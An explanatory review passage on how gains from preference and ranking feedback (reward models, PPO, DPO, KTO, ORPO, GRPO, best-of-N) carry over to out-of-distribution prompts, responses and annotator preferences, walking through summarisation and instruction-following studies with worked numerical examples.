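# Out-of-distribution generalisation of models trained with preference or ranking feedback

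## What are preference and ranking feedback, and what counts as out of distribution?

Language models acquire most of their knowledge by learning to predict the next word in a large body of text. A model trained only this way tends to continue a question rather than answer it, so developers train it further, commonly with judgements of which output is better. People or other language models make these judgements on a particular set of prompts, such as Reddit posts to summarise, but users later bring many other kinds. Out-of-distribution generalisation is the extent to which the improvement from this further training persists when the prompts, the outputs or the judges' tastes differ from those in the training data.

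Comparative judgements became a standard training signal for a practical reason. People may find it easier and faster to evaluate or rank outputs than to write a full answer of the required quality, as Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*.

### One post and three summaries

Suppose a Reddit user has written four paragraphs about a flatmate who has missed two months' rent. Both names are on the lease, and the user asks whether to tell the landlord. There are three candidate summaries:

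- A: "Flatmate has missed two months' rent and we share the lease. Should I tell the landlord?"
- B: "My flatmate is terrible with money."
- C: "Flatmate owes rent, what do I do?"

*Preference feedback* is a judgement that one of two outputs for the same prompt is better. *Ranking feedback* is an ordering of three or more outputs for the same prompt, such as A first, C second and B last. This ordering implies three preferences (A over C, A over B and C over B), and an ordering of K outputs implies K(K−1)/2. An annotator who judges the pairs one at a time can contradict herself by preferring A to C, C to B and B to A, which is impossible in a single ordering.

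Researchers have collected both pairwise choices and rankings. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), human evaluators chose between two summaries of a post at a time. The summaries came from several sources, including the current model, the initial model and the reference summaries in the dataset. To collect comparisons faster, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, had annotators rank between four and nine outputs per prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. Theoretical work such as *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) calls such rankings "K-wise comparisons".

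Other formats fall in between. *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023) lists choosing the best output from a group. Choosing A from the three summaries shows that A beats B and C, but not how B and C compare. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, annotators compared two outputs and also rated how much better their choice was, on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure. This rating adds information to the comparison without making it a ranking.

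### From examples to a reward model

The usual pipeline begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train a pretrained model to reproduce example outputs. For the summarising task, Kirk and colleagues use about 120,000 Reddit posts with accompanying summaries. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to each of these summaries, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The resulting SFT model can write summaries and is the starting point for the rest of the pipeline.

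Next comes the reward model, a model trained on feedback to give an output a numerical score. Developers take a language model and attach a small layer that returns a single number for a prompt and an output together. Kirk and colleagues train theirs on about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. The comparisons contain no numbers, only winners and losers, so training needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. Nearly everyone uses the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

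$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

In this formula, x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are two outputs, and r(x, y) is the score of output y for prompt x. The left-hand side is the probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂. The letter e is the constant 2.718…, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability. If summary A scores 2 and summary B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the model predicts that 82 judges in 100 will choose A. Scores of 102 and 100.5 give the same prediction, because it depends only on the difference.

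Training then adjusts the scores until the choices that people in fact made become as probable as possible. In symbols, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta)\big], \qquad \Delta = r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)$$

where Δ is the winner's score minus the loser's, D is the set of comparisons, y_w is the output that the annotator preferred (the winner), y_l is the rejected one (the loser), φ stands for the adjustable weights of the reward model, and 𝔼 is an average over the comparisons. If the annotator chose A, the scores above cost 0.20. Had she chosen B, the same scores would have cost 1.70, and training would have pushed them towards the opposite order.

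The loss only compares outputs for the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats two reward functions as equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. So if the summary of a Reddit post scores 3 and the summary of a news article scores 5, that does not mean the news summary is better, and average reward is a poor way to compare performance in two domains.

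Papers often call this formula a "ranking loss". Meta's report on Llama 2 uses the term "binary ranking loss". Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, use "pairwise ranking loss", as do two papers on reward models, *Skywork-Reward* (2024) and *GRAM* (2025). All of these losses compare only two outputs at a time. InstructGPT is more confusing, because the annotators did rank more than two outputs, but the developers split those rankings into pairs before computing the loss. A loss that uses a whole ordering at once is usually based on the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to three or more items. The word "ranking" in a paper is therefore not evidence that the training used ranking feedback in the sense defined above. To find out, one has to check how many outputs the annotators ordered and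 how many of them enter each term of the loss.

### Best-of-N, PPO and DPO

The simplest use of a finished reward model to set up is best-of-N, which means sampling N outputs and keeping the one that the reward model scores highest. Kirk and colleagues, for example, sample 16 summaries per post from the SFT model. Best-of-N leaves the SFT model's weights unchanged, which is why *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, classes it as an inference-time method rather than a form of training. Each answer takes N times the computation. Researchers can compare best-of-N with a fully trained model to investigate what causes a behaviour. If the two behave alike, the reward model is the likely source, but if they differ, the optimisation method must have contributed. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, notes that a larger N raises the risk of choosing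 an output that scores highly because of an error in the reward model.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the weights instead. The model writes an output, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely in future. The standard algorithm is PPO (proximal policy optimisation), and the goal is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

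Here π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training, with weights θ, gives to output y after prompt x. Papers call this model the *policy*. π_ref is the same quantity for a frozen reference model, usually the SFT model. The first term is the average reward of the policy's own outputs on prompts drawn from D. The second term is the KL penalty. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π_θ/π_ref) over the policy's outputs. It is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities move further apart, and β sets its weight. With β at 0.05, the value Kirk and colleagues use, the penalty for an output that is 100 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model is 0.05 × log 100, or about 0.23 points of reward.

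Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers, and it keeps outputs close to those on which the reward model is accurate. Unfamiliar data is therefore already a problem in ordinary training, even when the domain stays the same.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches for the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: for any reward r, the model that maximises the KL-penalised objective is

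$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The optimal model takes the reference probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with reward. Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). Nobody can cheaply compute Z(x), since it runs over every possible output, but the Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there Z(x) cancels. Putting the result into the reward-model loss yields the DPO loss:

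$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

At the start of training, the model and the reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. Suppose training doubles the probability of summary A and halves that of summary B, with β at 0.1. The bracket becomes 0.1 × (0.693 + 0.693), or 0.139, and the loss falls to 0.626. The quantity β log(π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) is the *implicit reward*, and any DPO-trained model can use it to score outputs as a reward model does. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger when the rejected output has the higher implicit reward.

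PPO trains online, on new outputs from the current model, while DPO in its basic form trains offline, on a fixed set of outputs collected beforehand. Later methods include KTO, which needs only single outputs marked good or bad; ORPO, which adds a preference term to SFT; and GRPO, a relative of PPO.

Developers now train models in more stages. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes Tülu 3, an open recipe with about a million examples for SFT, about a million preference pairs, and a final stage of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. With so many stages, it is hard to tell whether the preference step caused a change in a model's behaviour on unfamiliar data. Karouzos and colleagues start from pretrained models with no further training to isolate what each stage contributes.

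### Three kinds of shift

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, describe a preference dataset as the product of a chain of draws: a prompt, then two responses to it, then a label that marks the winner. The probability of any one entry is a product of three factors,

$$P(x)\;\times\;P(y_1,y_2\mid x)\;\times\;P(\text{label}\mid x,y_1,y_2)$$

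and each factor can change between training and use.

A *prompt shift* is a change in the first factor. For example, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, with labels from the same annotators.

A *response shift* is a change in which model or person wrote the outputs being judged, while the prompts stay the same. Lin and colleagues produced one by having two versions of Llama 3 write new answers to the prompts in UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions. Response shift also arises unintentionally. As Meta's developers improved Llama 2-Chat, its answers became less like those they had used to train the reward model, so the developers gathered new comparisons with the latest version before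 each further round of tuning.

A reward model judges text that others wrote, so the prompts, the responses or both can be out of distribution. A model that writes summaries can be given new prompts, but it produces the responses itself. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) separated the two shifts for a reward model by taking English posts and summaries and machine-translating only the post, only the summary, or both into French, Spanish or German.

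The remaining factor is the label. In a *preference shift*, the prompt and the two responses stay the same, but people choose differently between them. In an example from Xu and colleagues, most of the training annotators prefer completion 1, so the model learns to produce it, but the developers then release the model to a population that prefers completion 2. In the rent example, one group may want the shortest summary that makes sense and choose C over A, while another wants every fact that bears on the decision. Xu and colleagues name region, demography, language and social trends among the causes. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the term "preference drift" for tastes that change over time.

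*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) adds the case where annotators fall into groups with stable preferences, but the proportions of the groups change between training and use. This can change the average preference even if no individual's preferences change. The paper's method allows for shifts in group proportions, prompts and preferences, but holds the response pairs fixed, on the grounds that an offline dataset fixes them.

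Real changes of domain usually alter several factors at once. Karouzos and colleagues move from questions on a Reddit forum for engineers to those on one for cooks. The format stays the same, but the topics and the kind of knowledge needed for a good answer both change. Lin and colleagues also train on one general dataset and test on five others, and they call the resulting shift a mixture. The size of a drop in score on such a test is not enough to identify which factor caused it. Below, *source domain* means the domain that supplied the feedback, and *target domain* means the different domain used for testing.

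### The feedback data as the point of reference

A test prompt can be new without being out of distribution. Researchers normally test on Reddit posts held back from training, which are in-distribution because they come from the same source as the training data. Kirk and colleagues do this too, and use CNN and Daily Mail articles as the out-of-distribution set. For instruction following, they use two out-of-distribution sets. One is drawn from a variety of public instruction and dialogue datasets, and the other contains instructions with several steps that build on each other.

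In these studies, "out of distribution" means different from the data used for fine-tuning, especially the feedback. The model may still have been trained on similar material during pretraining, which covers a large part of the public web, including news articles, their summaries and text in many languages. LeVine and colleagues conjecture that their reward model treats French or German text as fairly similar to its English training data because its pretraining included many languages. For many models, only the developer can check what the pretraining data contained. Lin and colleagues list this as a limitation of their own comparison, since their models' pretraining data is not public.

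Target-domain text can also enter training during SFT. In some of the configurations Karouzos and colleagues compare, the model learns from example outputs in the target domain, while all the preference labels come from the source domain. The target domain is still out of distribution for the preference feedback, but it is less unfamiliar to the model.

A model trained on Reddit comparisons may score well on news articles because it learned something general about summaries from the feedback, or because it could already summarise news. Kirk and colleagues describe it as an open question whether the breadth of such models comes from the fine-tuning method, their size, or the range of the pretraining data. Telling these explanations apart requires the starting model's score on the target domain as well as the final score.

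### Target score, generalisation gap and gain retained

The basic score is usually a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's output to a reference output. The judge is often a language model. Kirk and colleagues used GPT-4, and Karouzos and colleagues used GPT-5-nano. For a reward model, the score is accuracy, the share of pairs in which it gives the higher score to the output that people preferred, and guessing would give 50%. S₀ and T₀ are the starting model's scores on the source and target domains, and S₁ and T₁ are the scores after training on feedback.

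- The *target score* is T₁.
- The *generalisation gap* is S₁ − T₁, the source-domain score minus the target-domain score of the same model.
- The *gain retained* is (T₁ − T₀)/(S₁ − S₀), the improvement on the target domain divided by the improvement on the source domain.

They can rank two models differently. The numbers here are invented.

| | Source score | Target score | Generalisation gap | Gain retained |
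|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40 | 20 | 20 | – |
| Model A | 80 | 50 | 30 | 30/40 = 0.75 |
| Model B | 55 | 45 | 10 | 25/15 = 1.67 |

Model A is the better choice for someone who needs news summaries, because it wins 50 out of 100 comparisons while model B wins 45. But model B has the smaller gap and the larger gain retained. Its gain retained is above 1, which means it improved more on the target domain than on the domain that supplied the feedback.

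A small gap is good only if the target score is also high. The gap grows whenever a method improves the source score more than the target score, even if both improve a great deal. The starting model, which has had no feedback training, has a smaller gap than model A. A method that lowered the source score to 20 and left the target score unchanged would have a gap of zero.

Gain retained accounts for the starting score, which the gap ignores, but it is unstable when the source gain is small. If model B's source score were 50 rather than 55, a difference that can arise by chance on a modest test set, its gain retained would rise from 1.67 to 2.5. The same five-point change would raise model A's only from 0.75 to 0.86. If the source score falls during training, the ratio is no longer meaningful, because dividing one loss by another gives a positive number, just as dividing two gains does.

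Win rates are also hard to compare across domains because the reference outputs differ. A model that summarises Reddit posts and news articles equally well will have a lower win rate on news if the news references are harder to beat. Kirk and colleagues also run head-to-head comparisons, in which the judge sees two models' outputs for the same prompt, without a reference. By this test, a model generalises better than the other if its share of wins is higher in the target domain than in the source domain.

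## Do gains on the training task carry over to other data?

In most experiments, a model trained on feedback from one domain also outperformed its starting model in another domain, even when both models scored lower there than in the first. The oldest evidence comes from work on summarisation.

### Early evidence, 2020 to 2022

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that, on Reddit posts, human labellers preferred the summaries of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised fine-tuned model ten times its size. The OpenAI researchers then had their models summarise CNN and Daily Mail articles without further training.

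The models had learned to write summaries about half as long as those of models trained on news. Labellers scored each summary from 1 to 7 rather than choosing between two, because their choice would have depended partly on length. All the models in this table have 6.7 billion parameters.

| Source of the news summary | Average length (characters) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, no further training | 142 | 4.60 |
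| SFT on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
| SFT and RLHF on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| SFT on news | 300 | 5.40 |
| Reference summaries | 314 | 5.54 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

RLHF on Reddit posts raised the Reddit SFT model's score on news by 0.84 points. A model trained by SFT on news summaries scored 0.99 points higher than the Reddit SFT model, so RLHF on Reddit posts achieved about 85% of that improvement. SFT on Reddit summaries, by contrast, left the larger model slightly worse at news than the pretrained model, which was given examples of good summaries in its prompt, and made the 1.3-billion-parameter model only slightly better.

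Some of the 0.84 points came from length, since the RLHF model's news summaries were 48 characters longer than the SFT model's. The researchers estimated that another 100 characters would raise the score by 0.38 for the SFT model and 0.87 for the RLHF model. At those rates, the extra length accounts for 0.18 to 0.42 points, at most half of the advantage. The RLHF model also benefited from thousands of hours of labelling that the SFT model lacked. The researchers could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality example summaries, so the experiment does not separate the effect of feedback from the effect of more human work.

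The references are a poor standard for news. Labellers scored them well below the first three sentences of the article, and the researchers examined 20 cases where the gap was at least three points. In 13 of these, the reference left out a key point, because news sites often write such highlights for readers who have already seen the headline. In 10, it contained information not in the article. Nearly matching these references is therefore less impressive than it sounds, and later win rates on the same dataset have the same weakness.

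Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, tested a task with no single right answer. Small groups of people in the United Kingdom wrote their opinions on a political question, such as whether to lower speed limits, and a model with 70 billion parameters wrote 16 drafts of a statement that the whole group might accept. A reward model, trained on pairs derived from participants' ratings, predicted how strongly each member would agree with each draft. The system kept the draft with the highest average predicted agreement, which is best-of-16 sampling rather than reinforcement learning.

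To create a shift, the researchers sorted 2,922 questions into 110 topics and kept some topics out of training. Participants agreed more, on average, with the model's statements than with other members' opinions 78% of the time on familiar topics and 76% of the time on new ones. In a stricter comparison, between each participant's favourite statement and favourite human opinion, the model's win rate fell further, from 65% to 59.5%. On new topics, the model also kept a similar lead over weaker versions of the system, including the same SFT model without the reward model. But the shift was mild, because a language model had generated the questions from 152 handwritten examples, most of which asked whether "we" or "the government" should do something, so the new topics came in a familiar form.

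### SFT, best-of-16 and PPO on the same tests

The 2020 experiment showed that the complete pipeline transferred to news, but not which stage was responsible. To separate the stages, Kirk and colleagues compared three systems built on LLaMA 7B, a model that Meta released in 2023: an SFT model, best-of-16 sampling from that SFT model, and a model trained further with PPO. They trained all three on Reddit posts and then tested them on summarising news. To save computation, they updated only the last fifth of the layers. They chose the learning rates using only held-out Reddit data, because a developer would not normally have target-domain data for that purpose.

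The instruction-following models came from AlpacaFarm, a research framework for studying feedback methods, and also started from LLaMA 7B. The SFT model was trained on answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003, and the reward model on human preferences between the SFT model's own outputs. The source-domain test used newly generated instructions of the same type as the training set. The public prompts, known as AlpacaEval, were the easier shift, and the multi-step instructions, such as listing the contents of a first-aid kit and explaining why each item matters, were the harder one.

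GPT-4 judged every output against a human summary or an answer from text-davinci-003. Kirk and colleagues plot the win rates without giving the numbers, but the order of the methods is clear.

| Test set | Order by win rate | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts (source) | Best-of-16, PPO, SFT | – |
| News articles | Best-of-16, PPO, SFT | Similar for all three |
| AlpacaFarm instructions (source) | PPO, best-of-16, SFT | – |
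| AlpacaEval | PPO, best-of-16, SFT | Similar for all three |
| Multi-step instructions | PPO, best-of-16, SFT | Much smaller for PPO than for SFT |

RLHF with PPO and best-of-16 both beat SFT on every test set. Best-of-16 also beat PPO on summaries, though it required 16 times as much sampling, while PPO did better on instructions. The researchers did not investigate why, but they note that the tasks differ and that the models for the two tasks were trained somewhat differently.

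Similar gaps may look like a draw between feedback training and SFT. They are in fact good news for feedback, because here the SFT model is the starting model. In the notation of the previous section, if the two gaps are equal, then

$$S_1 - T_1 = S_0 - T_0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad T_1 - T_0 = S_1 - S_0$$

and the gain retained is exactly 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the SFT model wins 40% of comparisons on Reddit and 20% on news, while best-of-16 wins 55% and 35%. Both have a gap of 20 points, and selection by the reward model is worth 15 points in each domain. News is harder for both, but the improvement from feedback has survived in full. A gap smaller than the SFT model's, like PPO's on multi-step instructions, means a gain retained above 1.

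The abstract of Kirk and colleagues' *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* makes a stronger claim than the results support. They write there that RLHF generalises better than SFT, "particularly as the distribution shift between train and test becomes larger". In the slides for their conference talk, they list RLHF under "Strong Generalisation" and SFT under "Weak Generalisation". But in the paper's discussion, they call the results mixed once they control for source-domain performance. RLHF did better than SFT on the hardest instruction test, and similarly or slightly worse on the easier shifts.

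On this evidence, the RLHF model is a better choice than the SFT model for an unfamiliar domain, since its target score was higher every time. It is much less certain that RLHF also makes a model less sensitive to a change of domain. The evidence for that comes mainly from one test set and one family of released models. AlpacaEval provides some support, since RLHF's win rate against SFT was about 3.5 points higher there than on the source-domain instructions. The evidence that the advantage grows with the size of the shift is weaker still. Moving from Reddit posts to news articles is also a large shift, which the researchers describe as difficult, but RLHF's generalisation gap there was no better than SFT's.

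Length may again be part of the explanation. Kirk and colleagues mention that their RLHF models tend to write longer outputs, and they describe no correction for length in the instruction-following comparisons. Instructions with more parts need longer answers, so a model that writes more has an advantage on them even if it has learned nothing general about following instructions.

### Where the drop on news comes from

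If the SFT model and the reward model both performed worse on news, these drops should compound in best-of-16 and give it a larger gap than SFT alone. In the experiment, the gaps were the same.

Kirk and colleagues also tested the reward model separately. It agreed with human preferences on 75.8% of held-out Reddit pairs and 71.6% of news pairs. Human labellers also agree with one another less often on news (about 66%) than on Reddit (about 70%), which lowers the maximum accuracy any model could reach. They conclude that the reward model may have generalised without any real loss, and that the fall in best-of-16's win rate came entirely from the SFT model.

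*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) supports the first half of this argument. It reports that its larger reward model, also trained only on Reddit comparisons, agreed with labellers on 66.5% of news pairs, while labellers agreed with one another on 66.9%. The second half is less secure. A reward model that is accurate on pairs from an existing dataset may not be as good at choosing the best of 16 summaries by one particular model, because those summaries may differ much less from one another. The argument also depends on losses in the two models showing up as a larger gap in percentage points. They may not, since the same improvement in quality can raise the win rate more in one domain than in another.

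If the explanation is right, more or better preference labels from the source domain would do little to improve best-of-16 results on news, because those results are limited by the quality of the 16 candidates, which only a better generating model can raise.

### The judge and the size of the model

All of these win rates come from GPT-4, so their reliability depends on how closely its judgements match people's. On existing preference data, GPT-4 agreed with human choices 71.7% of the time for Reddit and 65.5% for news, about as often as human labellers agree with one another. Kirk and colleagues also asked people to judge some of the same summaries as GPT-4, using 25 inputs from each domain and two labellers for each.

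| Win rate against the reference | Reddit, SFT | Reddit, RLHF | News, SFT | News, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 40% | 40% | 8% | 24% |
| Human labellers | 40% | 48% | 30% | 30% |

RLHF gained 8 points on Reddit and none on news according to the human labellers, but none on Reddit and 16 points on news according to GPT-4. With 25 inputs per domain, chance could easily produce any of these differences, so the sample neither confirms nor overturns the main result. The best human evidence that RLHF helps on news is still the 1-to-7 ratings from 2020, which showed a large advantage over SFT even after allowing for length.

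A second set of experiments used OPT, an older family of models, in five sizes from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. This time, the training and test posts both came from Reddit. The researchers trained on posts shorter than the median and tested on longer ones, trained on posts with more negative sentiment and tested on the rest, or trained on a relationships forum and tested on all the others. At the largest size, best-of-N ranked first, PPO second and SFT last in all three tests, both on posts like the training data and on posts unlike it. PPO's generalisation gap tended to shrink as the models grew.

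The scores in these experiments came from another reward model, trained on all the human comparisons, including those for the posts used as out-of-distribution data. Its training data therefore covered the target domain better than the training data of the models it scored. But it was trained on the same labellers' choices as the reward models used for PPO and best-of-N, so it may share their errors and overrate outputs that exploit them. SFT uses no reward model, so it would not benefit from these errors.

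LLaMA 7B and OPT differ from current models in size and number of training stages, so extending the trend from 6.7 billion parameters to today's systems is a guess. Kirk and colleagues also did not test DPO or related methods, which Karouzos and colleagues tested under a change of domain in 2026.

### The loss of variety

Feedback training clearly made the model's summaries less varied. Kirk and colleagues drew 16 summaries of each of 500 posts from the SFT model and from the PPO model and measured how much the summaries of the same post differed. One measure is the proportion of distinct word sequences, adjusted for length. A second is the distance between numerical representations of the summaries' meanings. A third is how often sentences from different summaries contradict or imply one another, as judged by a separate model.

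With LLaMA, PPO produced much less variety than SFT on the first two measures and about the same on the third. With OPT at 6.7 billion parameters, the score for distinct word sequences fell from 0.79 to 0.07, and the score for differences in meaning fell from 0.45 to 0.06. Such a model would give nearly the same summary each time if asked 16 times about the flatmate who owes rent.

The researchers also looked for a broader kind of uniformity, in which a model writes in the same way whatever the input. They took one summary for each of many posts and found that those from the LLaMA model trained with PPO were slightly less varied than those from the SFT model. They describe this as the first rigorous demonstration of the effect for RLHF. The evidence is not strong, because in the OPT experiments the difference was clear for the smallest model but had disappeared at 6.7 billion parameters,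 where PPO and SFT scored the same on all three measures.

The researchers tested whether a heavier KL penalty would preserve variety, since it should keep the model closer to the SFT model, whose outputs are varied. They trained LLaMA models with β at 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0. As the penalty grew, win rates generally fell, as expected, but so did the variety of summaries for a single post. The researchers do not explain the drop in variety, and they leave open whether a better method could keep both performance and variety.

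A win rate based on one output per prompt cannot measure this loss of diversity. The loss doesn't affect someone who wants a single good summary of an article, but it matters to a novelist who asks for ten plot ideas. It also matters to a developer who wants to apply best-of-N to a model already trained with RLHF, since choosing among 16 near-copies gains little. Kirk and colleagues suggest that SFT may be the better choice for uses that need a wide range of outputs, despite its lower win rates.

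The researchers' diversity results cover only summaries. Initial experiments with the instruction-following models showed no meaningful difference in diversity. The researchers suspect that the measures, designed for outputs of about a sentence, do not work well on long answers, particularly when one model writes longer answers than the other.

### Images and delivery routes

Similar transfer occurs outside text, though the feedback there is not a human choice between two outputs. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) trained Stable Diffusion, which produces an image by removing noise in many small steps. Their algorithm treats each step as a decision and makes the steps that led to high-scoring images more likely.

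In one experiment, an image model trained on prompts that combined 45 common animals with three activities: riding a bike, playing chess and washing dishes. A second model described each image in words, and the reward was how closely the description matched the prompt. After training, the image model followed prompts more faithfully, including prompts with animals or activities that were not in the training set, such as a capybara washing dishes or a duck taking an exam. Gains also carried over between training prompts. Before training, the model had never succeeded with "a dolphin riding a bike", so training on that prompt alone would have given it almost no successes to learn from. It improved on this prompt because it was learning from easier ones at the same time.

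These rewards are numerical scores, and for prompt-following they come from other models rather than people. A separate experiment rewarded attractive images, as scored by a predictor trained on 176,000 human ratings, and the effect also extended to animals outside the 45 in training. The results are therefore evidence that reinforcement learning on a narrow set of prompts can have broad effects, but they offer little evidence about preference feedback in particular.

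Route planning allows a more direct test of comparisons as a training signal. *Preference Optimization for Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trains neural networks to plan routes through a set of stops, either for one traveller (the travelling salesman problem) or for delivery vehicles with limited capacity. The usual training algorithm, REINFORCE, makes a route more likely in proportion to how much shorter it is than a baseline. As the network improves, its routes become nearly equal in length, so this signal weakens. Pan and colleagues instead train only on which of two routes is shorter. Their loss is derived in the same way as DPO's, except that a bonus for varied outputs replaces the KL penalty, so it needs no reference model. A program measures both routes, so the labels contain no human error.

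The score is the optimality gap, the percentage by which a route exceeds the best solution available, so lower is better. For a network called POMO on familiar problems with 100 stops, training on comparisons reduced the gap from 0.15% to 0.07% for the single traveller and from 1.76% to 1.37% for delivery vehicles. The researchers then tested ELG, a network designed for generalisation, on standard collections of problems that differ from randomly placed stops. With no further training, its average gaps were:

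| Test collection | Trained with REINFORCE | Trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| TSPLib (single traveller) | 3.08% | 3.00% |
| CVRPLib (delivery vehicles) | 6.03% | 5.94% |

ELG still did better when trained with comparisons, but by only 0.08 percentage points. The results on familiar problems don't include ELG, so we can't tell how much of any gain carried over. The figures do show that the training signal matters much less than the shift to new data and the design of the network. POMO trained with REINFORCE had a gap of 0.15% on familiar problems with 100 stops and 3.07% on TSPLib problems with up to 200. Across the neural networks that Pan and colleagues tested on TSPLib, average gaps ranged from 2.22% to 8.29%, a spread about 75 times as large as ELG's gain from comparisons.

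## Which training method loses least when the domain changes?

Karouzos and colleagues compared SFT, DPO, KTO, ORPO, PPO and GRPO under the same changes of domain. They conclude that offline methods specialise too narrowly in the source domain and that online methods, particularly GRPO, generalise better. Their scores support a weaker claim, because on one of their two models GRPO had a far smaller generalisation gap than DPO but scored almost the same on the new domain.

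### Three shifts and two models

The researchers started from two pretrained models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, and gave each one source domain and one target domain for three tasks.

For summarisation, the feedback was about 92,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries, from the dataset OpenAI released with its 2020 experiment. The target domain was news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. For question answering, the feedback came from the Reddit forum AskEngineers, and the test questions came from AskCulinary, a forum for cooks. For safety, the feedback covered about 12,300 pairs of responses to prompts about cybercrime, and the target domain was prompts about violence and physical harm. Each safety label marks which response is safer, so the preferred response may still be harmful.

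In the basic "source-only" setting, a model went through SFT on example outputs from the source domain, then preference training on comparisons from the same domain. Other settings dropped the SFT stage or changed its data. GPT-5-nano judged each summary against the reference summary, and each answer against the human-written answer that people had preferred. The safety score is the share of responses that OpenAI's moderation system did not flag.

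Both models are small compared with current systems. The study tests each shift in only one direction, so it does not show how feedback on news would transfer to Reddit. It also reports a single score for each configuration with no error range, so differences of a point or two mean little.

### How KTO, ORPO and GRPO work

With equal weight on good and bad outputs, as in this study, KTO's loss for a single labelled output is

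$$\ell = \begin{cases} 1-\sigma\big(\beta(r-z_0)\big) & \text{if the output is good}\\[2pt] 1-\sigma\big(-\beta(r-z_0)\big) & \text{if the output is bad}\end{cases} \qquad r=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here z₀ is the average KL divergence between the model and the reference model, which measures how far the model has moved overall. A good output has a loss below 0.5 only if its log ratio r is higher than this average. Suppose β is 0.1, z₀ is 0.5, and a good summary has become ten times as likely as under the reference model. Then r is 2.30 and the loss is 0.455. If the same summary were labelled bad, the loss would be 0.545, and training would lower its probability. Karouzos and colleagues had only pairs, so they split each one, labelling the preferred output good and the rejected one bad.

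ORPO does SFT and preference training in one step, without a reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_D\left[\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) + \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log\frac{o(y_w)}{o(y_l)}\right)\right], \qquad o(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{1-\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

The first term is ordinary SFT on the preferred output. The second, weighted by λ = 0.1, compares the odds of the preferred and rejected outputs. For example, if the preferred output has a probability of 0.2 and the rejected one 0.1, the SFT term contributes 1.61 to the loss and the preference term 0.04. At this setting, ORPO is mostly SFT with a mild push away from the rejected output.

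GRPO is an online method like PPO. To decide whether an output did better than expected, PPO trains a second network, which predicts the reward. GRPO instead samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and compares each with the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)+\eta}$$

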